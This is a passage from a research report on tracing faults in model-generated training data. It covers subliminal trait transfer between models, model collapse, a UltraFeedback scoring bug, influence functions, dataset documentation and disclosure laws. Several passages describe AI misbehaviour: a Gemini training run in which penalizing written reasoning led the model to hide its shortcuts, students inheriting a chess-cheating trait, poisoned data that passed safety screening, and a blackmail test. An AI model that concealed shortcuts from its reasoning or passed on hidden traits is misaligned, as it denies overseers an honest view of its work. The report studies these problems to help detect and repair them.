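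Cloud and colleagues had language models look for the trait in the filtered data, and the models could not reliably find it. In their replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from control numbers. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A stronger classifier might do better, but an auditor rarely has matching control data to train one on.

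### Why a shared base model matters

The owl preference passed between copies of the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a model from another developer. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version, for squared error, is short. Let the teacher and student start from the same parameters, and let Δ_T be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives showing how the model's outputs on some input respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by

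Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is the step size. Multiplying the two changes together gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher got its trait from a small training step that lowered some loss, such as one that penalizes not preferring owls, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. If the teacher and student start with different parameters, their J matrices differ and the product can be negative.

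The team also tested this on handwritten digits. They trained a small network to recognize digits. A student network with the same starting parameters then learned to copy only some extra outputs of the first network, which were unrelated to digits, on images of random noise. The student still recognized more than half of real digits, while a student with different starting parameters learned nothing useful.

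The theorem covers one small training step toward a teacher's full outputs, but real students take many steps on sampled and filtered text. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, and an owl prompt doesn't change them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an account that fits prompted teachers better, in which the student learns to add a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity.

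### Replications and limits

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the main result with animals and extended it to actors, politicians and chess moves. One student model gave Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for its control. But the effect varied widely. Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on the matching numbers, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect on any trait.

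Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that more complex traits can also pass to a student:

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters well | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Replies in French if the prompt has a female name | Number sequences | French in 23.5% of such cases | 0.0% with male names |
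| Cheats at chess | Number sequences | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The second student never saw a name or a French word in training. The best steering vector the team found raised letter counting only to 48.8%, so a single vector does not seem to explain everything the students learned. Transfer was always partial, and some of it required training on the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text.

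Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, raise the most serious doubt about how far these results apply. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its size. A student trained on numbers from a model that favored wolves named wolves 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, against a baseline of 8.9%. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing.

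All of Dubiński and colleagues' successful student models used LoRA, so their results do not resolve this objection. The original GPT results cannot resolve it either, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The danger is therefore better established for small adapted models than for the full training runs of large firms.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different base models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. A biased teacher can pass on a preference by paraphrasing ordinary text. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that preference labels alone can pass one on, which matters for AI feedback. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes acquired a related trait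 instead of the teacher's own, such as a liking for a different color, so testing only for the teacher's trait could miss the transfer.

A record of model-generated data should include, along with the text, the checkpoint and filter needed to reproduce each label, the teacher's base model, any fine-tuning it had, its full system prompt and the sampling settings. It should also name the base model and training method of every student. An engineer who finds a fault in a teacher can then identify the students most at risk. Running the same prompts through an unmodified copy of the teacher would supply control data.

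The visible content of training data can also mislead auditors. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that data that had passed safety screening could still misalign a model. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) showed that adding clean data can make poisoned data more harmful.

### Model collapse

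Confirmation bias and subliminal learning add something unwanted to a student, but training on generated data can also remove things. Suppose 1% of messages are in a rare dialect, and each generation of a model learns only from 100 messages written by the previous one. The chance that the first 100 contain none of the dialect is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the dialect is gone, no later generation can recover it, so the chance that it has vanished rises to over 80% after ten generations.

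In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used the term model collapse for the degradation of models trained on earlier models' output. Rare cases disappear first, and later generations drift away from the original data. The team fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the last one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Keeping 10% of the original data in each round greatly reduced the damage.

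Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers do not normally throw away their old data. They analyzed linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d features. Each generation labels T examples for the next one, with random noise of variance σ². The expected error after n generations is

replacing old labels: n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

keeping them all: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

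After ten generations, the error is 10 times that of the first generation if each dataset replaces the last, but only 1.55 times if the datasets accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65 times that of the first generation, because generation n's new errors affect only 1/n of the data. Experiments with language models and image generators gave similar results.

This convincingly answers the claim that collapse is inevitable, provided that developers keep their real data and can recognize it. Text collected from the web after chatbots became common may have no reliable sign of whether a person or a model wrote it. The formula also assumes that errors are random and have no consistent direction, so it does not cover a teacher that misreads every message in the dialect the same way. Noisy Student faced less risk of collapse than a language model trained on its own writing, because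 its photos were real and only its labels came from a model.

### A reversed score in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is a public preference dataset in which GPT-4 judged other models' answers to about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 gave each answer four scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, a written critique, and an overall score from 1 to 10. Developers often turned the overall scores into preference pairs by treating the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one.

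In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, sorted the preferred answers by score and found that several near the top were plainly bad. They then compared the scores with GPT-4's critiques and found highly negative comments beside a perfect 10. They soon identified hundreds of such cases and narrowed the problem to about 2,000. According to their bug report, answers with the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with scores such as 10, 8 or 7.5. A processing step may have treated low scores as fractions and multiplied them by ten.

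Argilla's staff noticed the problem by reading answers, and GPT-4's critiques showed where it arose. GPT-4's critique of the bad answer was negative, so its judgment was correct and the error must have entered between that judgment and the stored score. Fixing this required recomputing the scores but not replacing GPT-4 as the judge. Argilla trained a better model by using a different score, without collecting new labels.

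A version with only the chosen and rejected answers would have hidden all this. In training, the error would also have pushed the model toward some of the worst answers in the dataset. According to *Helpful or Safe?*, a version that reduces the four scores to a single verdict remains in wide use. An engineer who has only that version cannot tell whether an answer was chosen because it was more helpful or more honest.

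### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

Google's case involved a training signal rather than a stored dataset. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) as well as to its solutions. The model could avoid the penalty by solving the task honestly or by not mentioning the shortcut.

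Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

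Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google found the problem by comparing the saved solutions with the reasoning from the same point in training. It then identified the cause with a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. Without it, Google could not have ruled out that the mentions had stopped as an ordinary side effect of longer training.

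Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how OpenAI built an automatic detector, scanned past training runs with it, and found accidental grading of the models' reasoning. OpenAI concluded that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. The review also reports that graders had access to the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three Anthropic models. A scan like OpenAI's requires a saved record of what the grader received, because the scores alone do not show this.

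### Influence functions

In both of these cases, people compared two records that should have agreed. When no such pair exists, an engineer can work backward from a model's behavior to the training examples behind it. Influence functions estimate how the behavior would change if one example counted slightly more in training. Let L(z) be the loss on a training example z, and L(q) the loss on a query q, which pairs a question with the behavior to explain. With θ for the model's parameters, the influence score is

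I(z, q) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q)

The two gradients, written ∇, measure how each loss responds to small changes in θ. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained parameters. A positive score means that increasing the weight of z slightly would lower the loss on q, so z made the behavior more likely.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the loss gradients for a training example and a query are 2 and 3, and the curvature is 4. The example's score is 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5. Removing that example from a dataset of 10,000 would raise the loss on the query by about 1.5/10,000, or 0.00015. Many examples may therefore contribute to one behavior.

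Engineers cannot compute H directly for a language model, because with 7 billion parameters it would have 49 quintillion entries. A common method, EK-FAC, approximates each layer's curvature separately, using two much smaller matrices. *dattri-LLM* (2026) reports the time and memory needed to score one training run for 64 queries on a single high-end B200 chip. For a model with 7 billion parameters, full EK-FAC took 57 minutes and 139 gigabytes of memory. Its scores had a correlation of 0.40 with a reference based on leaving out training examples. A compressed version took about two minutes, but the correlation fell to 0.30.

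Checking the scores takes far more computation, because it means retraining without the suspected examples. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), the retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. The scores can also change with the random choices made in training. *Under the Influence* (2026) acknowledges this but, because of limited resources, analyzes only one training run for each of its small models.

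Subliminal learning is a hard test of influence functions, since these functions do not rely on what an example means. Weckbecker and colleagues scored number sequences for their contribution to animal preferences in three models, then trained student models on different parts of the data. For Qwen's preference for dogs, the top-scoring 30% of sequences produced the full effect, and removing high-scoring data greatly reduced it. The separation between high- and low-scoring data was much weaker for elephants. Across models, scores for whole sequences often failed, but scores for single tokens (here, parts of the number lists) were more reliable.

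A simpler method usually worked better on tokens. It finds the places where teachers with different favorite animals would have written different numbers, but it requires several comparison teachers, which an outside auditor is unlikely to have. Influence functions also need a query, so an engineer can use them to investigate a known fault, such as a preference for dogs, but not to search for unknown ones.

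### Comparing training stages

A cheaper approach is to save checkpoints throughout training and test each one. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used this method to find when models acquired their positions on topics such as immigration and abortion. They put 550 questions on 11 topics to each checkpoint and collected five replies to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that a reply supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. If v_t(s) is the average probability of stance s at checkpoint t, the drift between two checkpoints is

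M(s) = v_t′(s) − v_t(s)

The team also measured drift time, the share of training steps needed to get close to the highest or lowest value reached.

One Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration after fine-tuning on demonstrations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and most of the change came in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca barely changed its neutrality but raised its support by 15 points. Each shift matched the leaning of the dataset, as 72.3% of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Comparing the training stages thus traced the change to a dataset, and probably to the tendencies of the OpenAI models that had written its answers.

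Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later training on standard preference datasets changes a model's values very little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same position. Their evidence is mixed. Training on UltraFeedback with one method raised support for climate action by 27 points, a larger effect than Alpaca had on support for immigration. On artificial pairs whose answers clearly disagreed, a model's support for immigration rose by 53 points with DPO but not at all with the reinforcement learning method used for InstructGPT. Because the labels were identical, an engineer needs a record of the training algorithm as well as the data to explain the result.

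Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* similarly reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behavior came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on demonstrations, rather than from reinforcement learning. Comparing stages helps an engineer narrow the search, but a stage can contain millions of examples from many sources.

### Retraining without a source

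The most direct way to test whether certain data caused a fault is to remove the data, retrain the model and see whether the fault disappears. With model-generated data, the fault may remain. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, they found that dropping the examples did not remove these traits, but using a different teacher model's answers to the same prompts did.

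One possible explanation is that the remaining examples still carried the trait, while the new teacher's answers taught the student something else. Engels and Nanda could not identify which examples or features were responsible. Their result gives engineers a reason to keep every prompt and the name of the model that answered it, because they need both to replace a teacher's answers.

Removing a bad labeling function is much easier. Suppose an engineer discovers that the rule about swearing misses polite insults, perhaps because data programming gave it a low estimated accuracy. The vote matrix lists every message the rule voted on. The engineer deletes the rule's column, recalculates the labels and retrains a small classifier. The new labels will not depend on the deleted rule, although another function could still repeat its mistake.

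A teacher model has no such column. Its tendencies may affect every answer it wrote, in ways that neither reading the answers nor computing influence scores can reliably reveal, and each attempted repair may require an expensive training run. The fault can also spread beyond the first student. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research warns that if developers use a model's distorted reasoning to start training later models, those models could partly inherit the distortion. To repair them all, an engineer would need a list of every model trained on the first one's output.

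## What is recorded about alignment datasets

Researchers wrote the best-known templates for documenting datasets while people still supplied most labels. The templates therefore contain detailed questions about a labeler's age and pay, but hardly any about a labeling model's version or prompt. New laws in the European Union and California require AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, but the summaries are too general to help trace a bad label.

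### Templates written for human labelers

| Template | Items that assume a person | Items that also suit a model |
|---|---|---|
| Data statements, 2018 | Labelers' age, gender, race, native language, social class and training | Who wrote the labeling guidelines; statements for any source datasets |
| Datasheets, 2018 | Who collected the data and what they earned | Software used and how the team validated it; whether the raw data survives |
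| CrowdWorkSheets, 2022 | Demographics, pay, psychological risks, right to withdraw | Exact instructions; patterns of disagreement; how single answers became final labels |
| Croissant's responsible AI fields, 2024 | Human labels per item, labelers' demographics, labeling platform | A list of labeling software and its characteristics |

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed that every language dataset come with a description, so that readers could judge whose language and opinions the dataset represents. The paper defines the "speaker" who produced a text and the "annotator" who labeled it as people, though it notes that software often makes a first pass for people to correct. In an AI-feedback dataset, models may fill both roles, which leaves most of the description's demographic fields without an answer.

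The data statement template has a field that covers the people who wrote the labeling guidelines as well as those who applied them. This field has become more useful over time because, when a model applies a constitution, the views of the people who wrote it shape the labels most directly. The template also requires a dataset built from older ones to include their data statements. Applied to a judge model, the same rule would call for a statement about the judge's training data, which companies rarely describe publicly in any detail.

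*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a datasheet for each dataset, modeled on the sheets that describe an electronic component's properties and test results. Its questions cover labels that software inferred, such as a model's guess at someone's age, and how the team checked them. A careful team could describe a judge model in a datasheet. But a datasheet describes a dataset as a whole, and Gebru and colleagues state that they did not intend it for data provenance or version tracking. If one checkpoint labeled half of the comparisons and a later checkpoint labeled the rest, the datasheet could name both without identifying which comparisons each had labeled.

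*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) argues that requesters wrongly treat crowdworkers as interchangeable. In its worked example, an imaginary team labels 20,000 tweets for toxicity and deliberately recruits people who have experienced online harassment. Several questions in the paper's documentation template are easy to answer for a model, since its prompt is its exact instructions. The question of whose perspectives to favor is harder, because a team can tell a model to judge as a victim of harassment would but cannot assume that its answers match those of real victims. The template also has no field for the model's version or for the order in which it received two responses to compare.

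Croissant, unlike the other three, is a format that software can read. *Croissant* (2024) describes a file that lists a dataset's name, version, source files and structure. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) added 20 properties, six of which concern labeling. One gives the number of human labels per item, so if five models vote on every item and no person does, the correct entry is zero. Another lists the labeling software, with enough detail "to allow for replication or extension". A complete entry would include a judge model's checkpoint and prompt, but the property accepts any text, including just a model's name.

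MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind Croissant, announced that the newer version 1.1 of the format can record which people or software produced a dataset, a file or a single record, and from what. In the examples in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification*, software labels are credited to one named program for a whole column, while human labels have an annotator listed for each row, with an ID, gender and age. An engineer could also use the row-by-row method for models, with a checkpoint's ID in place of a person's, which would give outsiders something like Overton's source tags.

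The format recommends these provenance fields but does not require them. MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, and the Open Data Institute counts over 800,000 on the Hugging Face site alone. Both figures include files that contain nothing about who or what chose the labels. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced that every dataset submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, must include a minimal set of responsible AI fields, such as limitations, biases and intended use, and that reviewers would see a flag on any submission that did not. The rule does not apply to a company that keeps its alignment data private.

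### Audits by the Data Provenance Initiative

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked the licenses of 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections for fine-tuning language models, including Alpaca and Self-Instruct. Licenses are a good test of how well dataset creators and hosting sites record even simple facts, because the creators choose the license and can state it in a few words, though it doesn't show where a label came from.

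With help from legal experts, the team searched each dataset's paper and web pages for any license its creators had given it. The team then compared its findings with the information on three sites where developers look for datasets.

| Site | No license listed | Same category as the audit | More permissive than the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
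| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The team's own search found licenses for all but 31% of the datasets, so in most cases the information existed but was missing from the site. Mahari and colleagues found that contributors often mistook the license on a project's code for the license on its data.

The last column makes outright errors look more common than they were, because it includes restricted datasets for which a site listed nothing. On Hugging Face, these blanks account for 217 of the 505 cases. The site listed another 122 datasets, 28% of all the restricted datasets in the audit, as open to commercial use although their creators had limited them to non-commercial or academic use. A developer who trusted those entries could have broken the creators' terms.

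The audit also recorded which datasets contained text written by models. Such text made up 45.5% of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use, but only 12.8% of those open to commercial use. Part of this gap exists because the team counted OpenAI's terms, which forbid customers to use its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial license. It is disputed whether those terms bind someone who only downloads the data.

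The more serious finding for label debugging is that the original sources of datasets are often lost, because developers combine datasets into collections and others combine those collections again. Volunteers had to scan about 500 papers to recover the sources. The initiative has since extended its work to 3,916 text, speech and video datasets. Its 2023 records can show that a model wrote part of a collection, but they have no field for the model's checkpoint or prompt.

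### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The requirement has applied since August 2, 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could begin to impose fines in August 2026.

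The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for these summaries. Providers identify the model, give the size of the training data within broad ranges, and list their sources. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data as separate kinds of source. Under the template, providers also state whether they had AI generate data for training and, if so, which models generated it.

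Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring a record of the teacher model. But it applies to the training data as a whole, so a provider can name three teachers without linking any of them to particular examples. It is also unclear how a provider should treat a model that wrote none of the training text but may have supplied hundreds of thousands of preference labels by choosing between responses.

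Later changes to a model can divide the record among several companies. According to Mondaq, a company that modifies another company's model has to summarize only the content it used for the modification. Someone tracing a fault would then need both companies' summaries. Providers that keep training a model after release must update their summaries every six months, or sooner if the change is material.

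California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to provide a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop them. For labeled datasets, developers must describe the types of labels. "Preference labels" would seem to suffice as a description, whether contractors or a model chose the labels. Developers must also disclose whether they used synthetic data generation, but they don't have to explain its purpose.

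*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok learned from one of their drawings. A summary of the training data may reveal a dataset's source and when the developer collected it, but California's law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. An engineer tracing the origin of one label would face the same difficulty.

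The company xAI has challenged the law in court. A federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues, and on November 18, 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reverse that decision. California had urged the court to uphold the decision, arguing that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The court had not ruled by November 28. The appeal is about a temporary block, so a win for xAI would not by itself strike down the law.

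### What AI companies disclose voluntarily

AI companies usually publish a system card with each major model. These long reports deal mainly with the model's abilities and risks, and often describe its training data only very briefly. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, lists public web data, third-party data, data from labeling services and paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to share it, and synthetic data made by Anthropic. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, has a similar list that includes material from users, human trainers and researchers. Neither list includes the number of preference labels that came from models or the names of those models.

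Companies have sometimes disclosed far more about a particular fault. For example, Google's 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon gave figures on what happened when a grader penalized a model's written reasoning. Anthropic has published the constitution from which it generates much of its alignment data. Outsiders still cannot look up the labels produced by that grader or from that constitution.

The Allen Institute for AI documented Tülu 3 much more fully, releasing the training data and code along with the model in November 2024. For the AI-feedback data, several models answered each prompt, and a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and software picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. Outsiders can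 check a strange preference against this procedure, but they can rerun the ratings only while OpenAI continues to offer that version of GPT-4o.

NVIDIA was similarly open about the human annotations, reward model and prompts behind Nemotron-4 340B. Such openness remains unusual among large developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly study led by Stanford researchers, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. The 2025 edition used harder questions and added companies, so the fall does not mean every company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a commercial developer can meet most of the indicators.

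### A record for one AI-feedback comparison

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a funny reply to a colleague whose report contains a mistake. One response is "Great work as always. Maybe let an adult check it next time." The other is a gentle joke about typing errors. A judge model compares them, and the developer keeps this record:

| Field | Entry | Fault it can help to find |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Full text; written by model P, checkpoint 12, batch 7 | A batch of repetitive or unrealistic requests |
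| Responses | Both texts; model G, checkpoint 40; its base model, earlier fine-tuning, system prompt and sampling settings | A generator that passes on its errors |
| Judge | Model J, checkpoint 8; exact grading prompt | An update that changed the verdicts |
| Principle | Number 5, version 3: "Choose the response less likely to humiliate someone" | A badly worded rule |
| Order and probability | The gentle joke gets 0.90 when shown second and 0.46 when shown first | Position bias |
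| Label used in training | 0.68 for the gentle joke | A mistake in converting the scores |
| Filter | Kept, because the average is at least 0.60 | A rule that keeps unreliable labels or removes hard cases |
| Human spot check | Reviewer 31, who did not see the judge's answer, chose the gentle joke | An error that all the models share |
| Use | Reward model R, training run 3 | Other models that need repair |

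Here, the judge prefers whichever response comes second. Someone who had only the final label of 0.68 would mistake this for a moderate preference. If both probabilities are recorded, an engineer can count how often order changes the judge's choice across the dataset.

If the judge's original probabilities are kept beside the training labels, people can use them to find errors in later processing, as they did with GPT-4's critiques in UltraFeedback. When software limits the probabilities, as in Constitutional AI, the original values still show how confident the judge was.

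The dataset's documentation should describe the generator in detail because of subliminal learning. The developer should also keep the comparisons that the filter rejected, because without them a team would find it much harder to notice that the filter had removed the hardest cases, as Meta's code filter did.

These fields are most useful in combination. Suppose the finished assistant often makes condescending jokes. An engineer searches for comparisons in which a condescending response won and finds that most used version 2 of principle 5, which read "Choose the response that does not insult anyone". The judge had counted only swearing as an insult. The engineer selects every comparison made with version 2, runs the judge again with version 3, and uses the last field to find the reward models that learned from the old labels. This corrects the labels, but the responses still come from the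 old generator, so a trait hidden in their text may remain.

The human check is the only field with evidence from outside the chain of models. If reviewers check a random sample of 1,000 comparisons and disagree with the judge on 15%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. If the sample is spread evenly over 16 principles, each has only about 62 comparisons and a margin of about 9 points, so a team that suspects a problem with one principle has to check more of its comparisons.

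*Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) proposes a similar record for synthetic speech. It links each recording to the specification that produced it, the facts it should contain, its quality scores and its reviews, under a fixed identifier. The researchers tested this on 113 recordings of staff handovers in Japanese care work. Every recording had a transcript and checklist, but people had reviewed only some of the material. The researchers note that a record identifies what produced an example, but not how the example affected a model trained on it.

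### Objections to keeping such records

A complete record would reveal trade secrets that competitors could copy, including a company's prompts, principles and choice of models. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that even a datasheet may release proprietary information by accident. This is a good reason to limit what companies publish, but not what they keep, because their own engineers would do most of the repairs described above and already have access to the secrets. A company could also let an outside auditor read the full record under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rates.

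Datasheets take time because Gebru and colleagues want people to write them by hand and think about each answer. Software can fill in nearly every field of the AI-feedback record as it runs the judge. If the extra fields take up two kilobytes per comparison, a dataset of 300,000 comparisons needs about 600 megabytes, which is trivial for a company that trains large models. Old checkpoints take far more space. Human checks take labor, and at two minutes each, 1,000 comparisons would take one person about 33 hours. That labor still costs little compared with having to retrain a model because nobody can tell which labels were bad.

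A company may record whatever makes it look careful. When Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so the researchers spread these through the form. Incomplete disclosure can also be hard to prove. In a copyright case, Meta disclosed nine magazine issues spanning 17 years as training material. A federal judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine was "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

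An auditor can catch some false records by rerunning the stored judge on a random sample of the stored inputs and comparing the resulting probabilities with the recorded ones, allowing for small numerical differences. If someone altered 5% of the records, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them 99.4% of the time. But this check would not reveal records that the company left out, or a false claim that the dataset was the one used in training. The auditor would need access to the training system to test for those.

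Practitioners in the monitoring study discussed earlier often had provenance data, but it was not connected to the alarms about their models. Longer forms will not solve this problem. Mahari and colleagues note that people have to read datasheets one by one, whereas software can search and combine structured records from hundreds of datasets. Gebru and colleagues rejected automation because they wanted dataset creators to reflect on their choices. Both approaches are reasonable because they serve different purposes. A person should explain in writing why a principle exists and whom it might disadvantage. Software should monitor the other fields and alert an engineer when, for instance, the share of verdicts that depend on presentation order doubles after an update to the judge.
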